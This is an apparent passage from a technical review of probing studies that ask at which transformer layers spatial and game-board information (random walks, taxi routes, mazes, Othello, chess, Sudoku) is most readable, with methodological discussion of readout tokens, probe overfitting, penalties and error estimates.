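Baumgartner and colleagues also tested at which layer their random-walk model stops depending on the directions in the text. They gave it walks that form a loop, such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", where the next node must be "aa". They set the hidden states of all past direction tokens to zero at the input to one chosen layer, but kept the node names and the final direction ("EAST" in this example).

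If the layers before the removal have already transferred the necessary information to other tokens, the model should still answer correctly. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero for removal in the early layers, recovered over layers 6 to 8, and was 100% for removal at layer 8 or later. The coordinate probe, a quite different measurement, also did best at layer 8.

For the shortest loops, in which the walker takes one step and comes back, accuracy was already 65% at layer 1 and 100% at layer 2. The model doesn't need a map for these loops. Several attention heads in layer 1 attend from the latest direction to the node before the current one, which is the answer whenever the walker turns back.

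In another experiment, the researchers copied layer 1's output at a direction token from one walk into a second walk with a different direction. In 97.4% of trials, the model then named the node that lay in the copied direction from its current position in the second walk. Layer 1 therefore seems to supply an instruction such as "go east", which later layers combine with the position.

In the removal test, some of the failures in early layers could come from general disruption, because a hidden state of all zeros doesn't occur in normal operation. Accuracy also has to recover eventually in any model, because removing direction tokens after the last layer would change nothing. The recovery is informative because it came as early as layer 8, with several layers still to run. It shows that the later layers can do without the past direction tokens, but not whether they rely on the coordinates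 that the probe found.

Beckmann and colleagues found a similar running record of position in the Manhattan model. They removed position information from the hidden states of past moves and read the current intersection at layer 18. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they instead removed the information about which moves the taxi had made, accuracy was 99.0%. When they kept only the six most recent past positions, it was 91.7%. The model evidently updates recent positions with the latest move instead of adding up the whole ride each time.

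### Random walks and shortest paths

Models trained on shortest paths behave differently. Baumgartner and colleagues trained another GPT-2 small on texts that begin with a walk through all 16 nodes and then ask for the shortest path between two of them. They also trained a version further, replacing the opening walk with a random walk of 10 to 50 steps.

Removing the past directions reduced accuracy at every depth in both shortest-path models. Accuracy recovered gradually across the 12 layers, without the sudden transition seen in the random-walk model. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep relying on the listed directions and never combine them into a map that is sufficient on its own. PCA plots of the models' hidden states also look less like maps. In the model trained only on complete walks, nodes on opposite sides of the grid's horizontal midline have nearly identical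 hidden states. In the version with further training, a noisy grid persists through the middle layers and collapses into columns by layer 12.

The random-walk and shortest-path models differ in more than the type of route. The random-walk model received training feedback on every step of a 120-step walk. The shortest-path models received it only on the answer, which averages four nodes, so training did far less to encourage representing every position in the opening walk. In testing, the random-walk model had to name one node, while the shortest-path models had to produce a whole path. Averaging over paths of different difficulty could make a series of abrupt recoveries look gradual. Baumgartner and colleagues report coordinate R² only for the random-walk model, so the others may contain a map that PCA misses.

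The Manhattan models allow a better comparison, because two of them are the same size and both learned to predict the next token. The table gives the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify with at least 90% accuracy, and the layer that gave the best result. Width is the number of entries in each hidden state.

| Training routes | Layers | Width | Intersections identified | Best layer |
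|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12 | 768 | 12.7% | 6 (50%) |
| Shortest paths with noise | 48 | 1,600 | 17.1% | 43 (90%) |
| Random walks | 48 | 1,600 | 99.6% | 18 (38%) |
| Random walks | 48 | 384 | 99.7% | 40 (83%) |
| Random walks, with an added training goal | 48 | 384 | 99.9% | 36 (75%) |

A model trained on random walks represented position far more precisely than a model of the same size trained on noisy shortest paths. The models trained on shortest paths still represented the direction to the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues set that direction artificially, the taxi's route deviated from it by 23° to 26°, compared with 18° in the large random-walk model. Training on efficient routes may therefore teach a model the direction to its destination but not its exact position.

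The table also shows that the depth of the best layer can vary widely between similar models. The two random-walk models with the ordinary training goal have the same number of layers and identify almost the same share of intersections, but the best layer is 18 in the wide model and 40 in the narrow one. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that a narrower residual stream forces the model to spread the computation over more layers. The two best layers are 45 percentage points apart in relative depth, much further than the Qwen and Llama peaks for described positions, so the Qwen and Llama peaks may reflect model design as much as the nature of spatial information.

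Even within the wide model, different parts of the map become readable at different depths. Beckmann and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each intersection and fitted a linear regression, which predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988 at layer 6. Rough geography was readable even in a randomly initialised copy of the model, where the same regression reached 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude, probably because rides through neighbouring intersections tend to have similar origins, destinations and moves.

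### Walls in maze-solving models

Maze solvers have to represent where the squares are and which ones connect. In the two main studies, the prompt lists every pair of connected squares in random order, followed by the start and the target, and the model writes out the path. Each square has a fixed token, so its embedding can reflect its usual location. The connections are a better test because they change with every maze.

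Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, traced how two six-layer models assemble the connections between maze squares. A semicolon follows each pair of squares in the prompt. In the first layer, some attention heads copy both squares to that semicolon, whose hidden state then represents the connection between them. Three of the eight heads in that layer do this in one model, and all four do in the other.

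Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the connections. This second network describes each hidden state as a combination of a few active features. Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make a model plan a path through the wall. Switching features off worked less well. These results show that the models use a map that exists after the first layer, but the study has no layer-by-layer probe scores, so it cannot show whether the map fades in later layers.

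In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) used linear probes on a 12-layer model to predict whether there was a wall on each side of every square. They probed the last token of the prompt, which marks the start of the path. Average accuracy was highest at layer 2, 17% of the way up, and decreased in later layers. In their wider search, probes exceeded 90% accuracy on five models. Accuracy also peaked at layer 2 in four of these, and at layer 3 in the other.

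High accuracy is easier to reach here than it sounds, because the outer walls are always present and a 6×6 maze with no loops has openings between 35 of its 60 pairs of neighbouring squares. Probes that always predicted a wall on the outside and an opening everywhere else would be right 65% of the time. The best probes clearly beat that, so a single hidden state contained most of the maze.

The early peak fits the earlier finding that information stated in the prompt becomes readable quickly. The choice of token may also explain the decline. The token after the marker that opens the path is the starting square, which the prompt has already given, so the model can predict it without knowing where the walls are.

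Ivanitskiy and colleagues also converted each layer's hidden states into next-token predictions. After layer 2, squares the path could legally enter gradually became more probable than neighbouring squares behind a wall, so information about the walls still influenced the predictions as the full layout became harder to decode. But they measured these predictions at squares along the path, not at the marker they had probed, so the two trends could belong to different tokens.

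The late decline that Arghal and colleagues found in GPT-OSS-20B also comes from tokens at the end of the prompt. The locations of both the agent and the goal became harder to read, although some information about the goal was already readable at layer 7. Their probes were nonlinear, so the decline can't simply mean that the map changed from a linear form into one that a small neural network could still read.

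## How much of the board does a game-playing model lose in its last layers?

A small model trained on the board game Othello loses almost no information about the board in its last layer when researchers label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty". A linear probe using these labels misreads about 0.4% of squares after the seventh of the model's eight layers and 0.5% after the eighth. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", even a nonlinear probe's error rises from 1.7% to 4.6% in the last layer. The size of a late decline can therefore depend on how researchers label the squares.

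### Eight layers and a list of moves

Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs are trapped in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A disc can flip many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board. But a written game lists only the squares where the players placed their discs, so a reader has to work out every flip.

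Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million such lists, in which every move was legal but otherwise random. The model, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers and hidden states with 512 entries, and its only task is to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

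Li and colleagues then fitted probes at each layer to classify every square as empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. The table gives the probes' error rates in per cent. It also covers a second model, trained on championship games between human players, and an untrained copy with random weights.

| Layer | Random games, nonlinear | Random games, linear | Championship games, nonlinear | Untrained, linear |
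|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 21.9 | 12.8 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 20.4 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 20.6 | 9.4 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 21.1 | 9.8 | 28.3 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 21.6 | 10.5 | 28.5 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 22.2 | 11.4 | 28.7 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 12.4 | 28.9 |

For the model trained on random games, the nonlinear probe gets about one square per board wrong after layer 7 and about three after layer 8. The linear probe's error never drops below 20%, and it rises by 2.7 percentage points from layer 3 to layer 8. It also rises in the untrained copy, by 2.2 points across all the layers, so some of the increase in the trained model may be unrelated to what the model learned.

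The championship model has the clearest mid-layer peak. Probe error is lowest after layer 4 of 8, and after layer 8 it is almost as high as after layer 1. This model had far less training data. Li and colleagues started with about 140,000 games and set a fifth of them aside. About 5% of the model's top predictions were illegal.

### One square over two turns

Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found a linear form after noticing neurons that fired on every other move. One of them responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when one player was to move, and to the opposite colours when the other was, so it was apparently responding to which disc belonged to the player about to move.

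Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" suits the task, because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players. If every disc changed colour, White's legal moves would become Black's, so a model that represents discs this way can use the same rules on every turn.

Suppose a black disc stays on E3, unflipped, for two turns, and the model represents it with a single number, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours".

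| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the disc | Black | Black |
| Whose disc it is for the player to move | Mine | Yours |
| Number in the hidden state | +1 | −1 |
| Number if the disc were white | −1 | +1 |

To predict the colour, a probe would have to read +1 as black on the first turn and white on the second. A linear probe can't do this, as in the earlier example of two entries that agree or differ, but a nonlinear one can if the hidden state also indicates whose turn it is. To predict "mine" or "yours", a linear probe only has to check whether the number is positive.

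This also explains why linear probes for black and white are still about 75% to 80% accurate. They can recognise empty squares, which make up about 46% of the total. A probe that got all of these right and guessed the colour of every disc would score 46% + 54%/2 = 73%.

Nanda tested the idea by fitting one linear probe to positions with Black to move and another to positions with White to move. Each was nearly perfect on its own positions, and their directions for black and white were almost exact opposites. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then fitted a single linear probe to all positions with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and it reached 99.6% accuracy.

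The new labels also change how much the probe reveals about flips. *How High Is 0.6?* compared both kinds of probe with a baseline that uses the move list but never flips a disc. With the colour labels, the baseline got 80% of squares right and the linear probe on Othello-GPT got only 74%, so that probe gives no evidence that the model works out flips. With "mine" and "yours", the baseline got 81% and the linear probe got 99%.

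### Which column is the last layer?

Nanda and colleagues number their accuracy columns 0 to 7, while the earlier paper by Li and colleagues numbers them 1 to 8. Adding one to each of the newer paper's column numbers would be wrong for some rows. The newer paper's notation is also inconsistent. It defines column 0 as the token's embedding, before any layer, which would make column 8 the model's final state, but it takes the final prediction from column 7.

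The accuracies are a better guide to which layer each column represents. In column 0, the nonlinear probe for black and white scores 63.4%. A low score is expected at the embedding, where the hidden state reflects only the latest move and its place in the list. In column 1, the probe scores 88.6%, almost identical to the 88.7% that Li and colleagues found after layer 1. This row must therefore start before layer 1 and stop after layer 7.

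In the earlier table, the row for "mine" and "yours" appears to start after the first layer, because its first value, 90.9%, is far too high for an embedding that contains a single move. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own 8-layer model and number its layers from 1 to 8. If the row starts after layer 1, their results match it to within 0.1 percentage points in every column. A later probe also supports this reading. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, number layers from zero and report 99.4% at the end of layer 5, exactly the value in column 5.

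With the layers aligned, the error rates in per cent are:

| Layer | Nonlinear, black/white, Li and colleagues | Nonlinear, black/white, Nanda and colleagues | Linear, mine/yours, Nanda and colleagues | Linear, mine/yours, Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | – | 36.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
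| 4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4.6 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of the papers states this alignment, but the numbers make any other unlikely. Under this alignment, the last column in Nanda and colleagues' table compares the black/white probes at layer 7 with the mine/yours probe at layer 8. At layer 8, the error is 4.6% for black/white and 0.5% for mine/yours, and the latter is about one wrong square in every three boards.

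The last layer therefore still contains nearly the whole board, and something else must make the colours harder to read. One possible cause is that information about whose turn it is fades. A probe needs this information to convert "mine" into "black", but the model can choose a legal move without it once it has sorted the discs into "mine" and "yours". Fitting a probe for whose turn it is at every layer would test this.

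The directions that represent the board also seem to change near the end of the model. Nanda applied a probe fitted after the seventh layer to other layers without refitting it. It worked very well after the fifth layer but less well after the fourth and the eighth. Using one probe for every layer would show a late decline that disappears when each layer has its own probe.

### Other facts about the same board

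Some facts about the board become readable much earlier in the model than others. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether it appears in the move list, which a single attention step can determine. Nanda and colleagues' probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% immediately after it.

The scores follow a different pattern for discs flipped by the latest move. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify these discs and measured its F1 score, as a percentage, because few discs flip on any one move. The score rose from 74.76 in the first column to 97.13 in the sixth, then fell slightly to 96.82 and 96.3 in the last two. The two kinds of probe had the same training set-up, so these columns probably start after layer 1, as they do for "mine" and "yours". That would put the peak at layer 6 and the last value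 at layer 8, but there is no second set of results to confirm this.

The decline is less than one point, though it continues over two layers. It makes sense for the task, since a legal move depends on where the discs are now, not on which ones just changed.

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on their own copy of Othello-GPT and counted the features that predicted which discs were stable, meaning they could not flip again for the rest of the game. These features were most common in layers 2 to 4, while the accuracy of linear probes for the contents of squares kept rising with depth. But the counts varied between training runs. Corner discs are always stable, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may respond to edges and corners rather than stability. A lower count also doesn't prove that later layers contain less information,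 since they could spread it over more features.

Linear probes can read the board almost perfectly from a layer but be less accurate on facts that follow from the board, such as whether a move is legal. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) fitted linear probes at layer 5 of an Othello model. They identified the contents of squares with 99.4% accuracy, but whether a move was legal with only 89%.

A larger late decline may occur when a model must track two boards. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained 8-layer models on mixtures of Othello and variants with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Many move lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the list doesn't determine which board is correct.

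Chawla and colleagues tested how well linear probes recovered the variant's board on the squares where the two games disagree. The probe at layer 5 was the most accurate at every stage of the game. The probes labelled pieces "mine" and "yours", so colour labels can't explain why probes at later layers were less accurate. In models trained on either game alone, probes were more accurate at later layers than at earlier ones.

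### Legal moves before the full board

If the model always worked out the board before the legal moves, the board should become readable in an earlier layer than the moves. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right and the first at which the hidden state, converted directly into move predictions, ranked all legal moves above the illegal ones.

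From about move 30 of 60, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model can use simpler rules at this stage, such as checking whether an empty square has certain neighbours.

Requiring a perfect board makes this result more likely. A probe that classifies 99.5% of squares correctly would get all 64 right in only 73% of positions if its errors were independent. But the pattern remained when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the discs that make each move legal. The probes also became less accurate late in games, so the model may never compute the full board in some of these positions. The high averages for the last layer don't show this decline because they combine all stages of the game.

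### Is there a second copy of the board?

A probe finds one set of directions that predicts the board, but the model could have others. Singh and colleagues tested for others at the end of the sixth layer, which they call layer 5. For each square, they took the two directions defined by the differences between "mine", "yours" and "empty", and deleted them from the hidden states. They then fitted a new linear probe to the same 50,000 games. Accuracy on the test games fell from 99.4% to 33%.

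Singh and colleagues conclude that the representation is unique. A spare copy would also take up a lot of room in the hidden state, which has only 512 dimensions. Nanda points out that two directions for each of the 64 squares add up to 128.

However, 33% is surprisingly low. It is the chance level for three equally common states, but always answering "empty" would be right about 46% of the time. The new probe should have scored at least that, and information about the discs on neighbouring squares should have helped it do better. Either the 33% is an average that weights the three states equally, or something went wrong when Singh and colleagues refitted the probe. The test also covers only linear probes at one layer, so it cannot rule out a nonlinear copy or one in a later layer.

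### Chess at two depths

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) notes that Nanda and colleagues' method worked poorly on the Othello model trained on human games. Relabelling the discs may therefore not remove that model's late decline. Karvonen suspected the model had seen too few games, and trained two chess models on 16 million games from an online chess site. The models read each game one character at a time and predict the next character.

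A linear probe for each square chose among 13 options: blank, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Karvonen fitted one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's, which avoids alternating labels. The best probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the 8-layer model and 99.6% in the 16-layer model, compared with about 75% in untrained copies.

The smaller model represented the board most accurately at layer 6. The larger one didn't reach a similar, slightly higher accuracy until layer 12. Both layers are three quarters of the way through their models. Karvonen had expected a model to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. At least for these two models, relative depth is a better basis for comparison than the number of layers.

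Karvonen also tested whether a probe could use the hidden states to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. Its accuracy peaked at the last layer, at 88.6% in the smaller model and 90.5% in the larger one. Karvonen hypothesizes that the estimate of skill influences the choice of move in the final layers. Exact board accuracies are available only for the best layers, so they don't show how much of the board the last layer loses.

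### Rows, columns and boxes in Sudoku

In a Sudoku model, information about the board can look intact or badly degraded at the last layer, depending on which of two closely related facts a probe predicts. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new ones. They probed the token that marks the end of the clues, before the model had placed any digits, and described the grid in three ways.

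| What the probes predict | Middle layers | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit a cell contains | About 80% correct from layer 4 to layer 7 | Not stated |
| Which digits could still go in a cell (its candidates) | 100% in layers 4 to 6 | Sharply worse |
| Which digits a row, column or 3×3 box already contains | 100% | Still close to perfect |

The first description is the most natural for a person, but it gives the worst results in the middle layers. To fill an empty cell, a solver needs to know which digits are already in that cell's row, column and box, and the exact location of each clue matters less. The model represents most clearly the information that the game's rules depend on, as the Othello model does with "mine" and "yours".

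Kniazev and Fijalkow describe the information about rows, columns and boxes as absent in layers 1 to 3, present from layer 4, and stable through layer 7. Their evidence is that probes from layers 4 to 7 worked on one another's layers, while probes from layers 1 to 3 failed on all later layers. New probes fitted at each layer also became nearly perfect only from layer 4. This second result matters because the early probes could also have failed if the early layers stored the same information in different directions.

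The claim of stability is about these shared directions, so it extends only to layer 7. The information is still present in layer 8, where a newly fitted probe can recover it.

Candidates can become hard to read while rows, columns and boxes stay readable, even though a digit is a candidate for an empty cell exactly when its row, column and box all lack it. Suppose the hidden state has a number for each of the three, 1 if the digit is present and 0 if not. A linear probe can add them up, and the digit is a candidate if the total is below 0.5. Now suppose the numbers spread out, so that "absent" can be anything from −2 to 0 and "present" anything from 1 to 3. A threshold of 0.5 still reads each one perfectly. But a digit present only in the row could give 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, while a candidate could give 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, so the total no longer separates them.

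Something similar may happen in layer 8, where the model prepares its choice of the next move. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in the layer's feed-forward block that each respond when one particular cell has a single candidate left. Each one raises the scores of all nine digits for that cell by about 3, and the correct digit, which usually already scores highest, keeps its lead. These increases depend on how many candidates a cell has, not on which digits they are, so they could easily interfere with a probe that has to identify each candidate.

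## How far does the peak depend on the variable, the token and the probe?

The variable, the token and the probe all matter. Probes for variables unrelated to space often peak at about the same depth as probes for described positions, though at least one such variable stays readable through the last layer. In a comparison of 25 models, averaging over all tokens usually put the best layer in the first third of the model, while using a dedicated summary token usually put it in the last third. A probe trained on as little data as An and colleagues had could also overfit, making a mild late decline look like a collapse.

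### Variables unrelated to space

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested whether probes could predict a model's final answer from its hidden states while the model was still writing out its reasoning. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 12 tasks, ranging from counting digits to common-sense questions. The probes did best between the middle and the last layer. For their main analysis, they used layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layer 21 of 28 in a model they had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both 75% of the way up. The second model has the same architecture as the one in which An and colleagues found spatial peaks at layers 19 and 20, so those peaks may have little to do with space.

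A probe can also fail because the model hasn't computed the answer yet. In one task, the model had to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 just after the model had counted the second-to-last digit, and 0.97 just after the last one.

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models questions, each with five documents that contained one answer, no answer or two conflicting answers. They trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt to distinguish these three cases. In most of the models, the probe's accuracy peaked in the middle or upper-middle layers and then fell. The exceptions included the smallest model (90 million parameters) and the largest (32 billion), where accuracy peaked early. Word counts are unlikely to explain these results, because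 a classifier that used only the words in the prompt was right 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 69% to 91% for the probes.

Huq and colleagues also compared the base version of OLMo-2-1B with three versions that were trained further. The four curves had nearly the same shape and peaked at similar depths, and the extra training mainly raised the peaks. In An and colleagues' table, the best layer is 31 in base Qwen but 19 or 20 in the instruction-tuned version. The OLMo result makes such a large shift seem less plausible and adds to the suspicion that the base rows belong to another model.

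Probes for the number of tokens a model has left to write give a different curve. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, fitted linear probes to Qwen3-4B's hidden states as it solved school mathematics problems. The average error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle third, and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. The number of tokens left seldom determines the next word, since a model could easily continue a sentence the same way with 50 tokens left as with 150. A variable can therefore stay readable without being obviously useful for predicting the next token, perhaps because it correlates with something that is, such as which step of the solution the model has reached.

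Even a small change to the variable can alter the curve. In Othello-GPT, the late decline nearly vanished when researchers relabelled the discs from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours".

### One token or the average of all tokens

The largest comparison of readout tokens is *Reading Between the Layers* by Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026). It covers 25 models and 13 datasets, with tasks such as identifying a sentence's sentiment or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each of its 617 curves shows probe performance across the layers for one combination of model, dataset, readout and type of probe. The summary token in the table is one that models such as BERT add to the start of every text. BERT processes text in both directions, so this token's representation can contain information from the whole text.

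| Readout | Curves | Best layer in first third | In middle third | In last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 144 | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Summary token | 244 | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Last token | 150 | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Combined averages of two sentences | 79 | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

The first two rows differ in their mix of tasks as well as in readout, because Batra and colleagues averaged all tokens only when the task was to classify single texts. For that task alone, 33 of the 143 curves with other readouts (23%) peaked in the first third and 96 (67%) in the last. The readout therefore seems to matter even when the task is the same, although the two groups contain different mixes of models.

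It is unclear how far this applies to spatial probes, because none of the tasks was spatial and the 25 models had only 66 to 581 million parameters. Only four of the models were decoder-only, the kind that An et al. and Gurnee and Tegmark studied, and Batra et al. tested those four only on multiple-choice questions.

Those four models also show how misleading a best layer can be. They have no summary token, so the "summary token" readout was presumably the first token of the text. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can't draw on anything after it, and its hidden state contains almost no information about the right answer at any layer. The best layer was still in the first third for 11 of these 24 curves (46%), compared with about 8 if layers were chosen at random. On all 24 curves, some layer in the first third scored within 0.01 of the best, as we would expect if the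 curves were flat.

Huq and colleagues provide a more direct comparison in a decoder-only model, Qwen3-4B. With five documents, a probe was 86% accurate when it used the last token of the prompt, but only 64% when it used the average of all the document tokens. With 20 documents, the figures were 82% and 45%. Much of this gap arises because the question came after the documents, so no document token could contain information about whether the documents answered it.

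### How information moves between tokens

Attention copies information and leaves the original in place. Suppose a prompt describes where several objects are, asks about a cup, and ends with "The answer is". The model might work out the cup's position at the word "cup" by layer 10. At layer 15, an attention head might copy that position to the last token. Layers 16 to 20 would then use the copy to choose the answer, and later layers would overwrite the copy.

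A probe on the last token would then find a peak between layers 15 and 20. A probe on "cup" would find a plateau from layer 10, unless a later layer cancelled the position there too. Both curves would be correct, but neither would show how much information about the cup remained in the model as a whole. To measure that, researchers would have to fit a probe for every combination of layer and token position.

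Averaging over tokens doesn't solve this problem, because it dilutes information that only one token contains. If one token in 49 contains the position, the average contains it at 1/49 of its original strength. Unrelated variation in the 49 tokens partly cancels out, but if it is independent from token to token, it shrinks only to 1/7, so the position stands out seven times less clearly than at the single token. Averaging works best for information that many tokens share, such as the wording of the prompt, which is available from the first layers. This may be why averages often peak early, both in the study by Batra and colleagues and in Martorell's grid experiment.

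### Two thousand items and 3,584 entries

An and colleagues had fewer training items (2,000) than entries in each Qwen hidden state (3,584), and they don't state whether they used a penalty on large weights. Without one, standard software returns the smallest set of weights that fits the training items perfectly. A simple model gives an idea of how well such a probe does on new items. Assume that the entries are independent and vary equally, and let $R^2_\infty$ be the score that a linear probe would reach with unlimited training data. With $n$ training items and a larger number of entries $p$, the expected score on held-out items is about

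$$R^2_{\text{held-out}} \approx \frac{n}{p}\,R^2_\infty - \frac{n}{p-n}\,(1 - R^2_\infty)$$

The first term is smaller than $R^2_\infty$ because 2,000 items can determine only 56% of the 3,584 dimensions. The second term is the reduction in score from fitting noise in the training items. The table shows this model's results for three layers that differ in how well an ideal probe could read them. It also shows the score with the best possible ridge penalty, and with 20,000 items, about the size of Gurnee and Tegmark's smallest dataset.

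| Unlimited data | 2,000 items, no penalty | 2,000 items, best penalty | 20,000 items, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

With 2,000 items and no penalty, the measured score falls from 0.38 to almost zero when the true decline is from 0.90 to 0.70. A reader would conclude from that curve that the late layers had lost the position, although an ideal probe could still recover most of it. With the best penalty, all three scores are still far too low, but the decline is about the right size.

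Real hidden states don't fit these assumptions, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. A probe would need far fewer items to read a position stored in the strongest directions, so the table can't be used to correct An and colleagues' scores. But it does show that an R² of about 0.4 from 2,000 items is compatible with a position that is almost perfectly readable, and that how steeply scores fall late may depend on the size of the training set.

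### Penalties, scaling and nonlinear probes

A penalty brings a problem of its own, because its effect depends on how large the signal is. Suppose two layers contain the same coordinate without any noise, but the second stores it at a tenth of the size. For a single direction, ridge regression multiplies the ideal prediction by

$$k = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + c}$$

where $s$ is the size of the signal and $c$ is proportional to the penalty. With $c = 0.01$, $k$ is 0.99 for the first layer and 0.5 for the second. R² is $1 - (1-k)^2$, so it falls from almost 1 to 0.75 even though the second layer contains exactly the same information. If the hidden state instead grew with depth, the same penalty would become weaker, and the probes on late layers would overfit more.

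Huq and colleagues rescaled every entry before fitting their probes, which removes differences in overall size between layers. But a coordinate is usually spread over many entries, and it can still be a weak component of each after rescaling. Tuning the penalty separately for each layer guards against this better. A nonlinear probe trained in small steps also needs its learning rate tuned for each layer, since a rate that suits one layer may be too low for another.

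How much a nonlinear probe helps also depends on the model. When Huq and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, validation accuracy rose from 73% to 83% for OLMo-2-1B but only from 91% to 92% for Qwen3-4B. Merzouk and colleagues used linear probes to predict the number of tokens left to write, and these did about equally well throughout the upper third of the layers. They note that an earlier study with nonlinear probes found layers 8 to 15 most informative, and conclude that the best layer depends on the set-up.

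### How precise is an R² of 0.37?

The best score for relations in An and colleagues' English Qwen results, an R² of 0.37, comes from 200 test items. For a probe that has already been fitted, the approximate standard error of R² is

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{4R^2(1-R^2)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.37 \times 0.63^2}{200}} \approx 0.05$$

where $n$ is now the number of test items. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.26 to 0.48. The formula is for a single normally distributed variable, and An and colleagues predicted three coordinates. If the errors in the three are independent, averaging them would reduce the standard error to about 0.03. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the variation that would come from fitting the probe to a different set of training items.

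The difference between two layers' scores can be estimated more precisely than either score if both layers are tested on the same items. An item with a long chain of relations is likely to be hard at both layer 19 and layer 20, so an unlucky selection of items lowers both scores. Suppose each score has a standard error of 0.054. If each layer had its own test items, the standard error of the difference would be 0.054 × √2, or 0.076. If both layers use the same items and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.054 × √(2 × 0.1), or 0.024. A difference of 0.06 would be fairly convincing with these shared items, but unremarkable with separate ones.

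Researchers can use bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in the difference in R² between two layers without assuming a correlation. They draw 200 items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. Repeating this thousands of times gives an interval for the difference. Huq and colleagues used bootstrapping with 10,000 draws from 1,435 test items, but applied it to their probes' overall accuracy, not to differences between layers.

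Reporting the best of many layers inflates the score. If all 28 layers had a true R² of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.054 and independent errors, the highest of the 28 scores would be about 0.41 on average. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9 between layers, it would be about 0.33. The bias is smaller for a curve with a clear peak, because only the few layers near the top could plausibly have the highest score.

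Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of items and scoring it on another. Huq and colleagues set aside 10% of their questions to choose the layer and 20% for the final test, and Barenholtz took a similar precaution with place names. An and colleagues mention only a training set and a test set, so their best scores are probably a little too high.

It is also uncertain which layer is best. Bootstrapping can give a range of layers that might be the best, and Batra and colleagues also report the earliest layer that scores within 0.01 of the maximum. When scores plateau, that layer describes the curve better than the highest-scoring layer does.

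### Controls for a layer-wise claim

Some of a curve's shape may come from the network's architecture or from the probe. To show what the architecture contributes, researchers need a full curve for an untrained copy of the model, because the untrained copy's scores can also change with depth, as they did in Othello-GPT.

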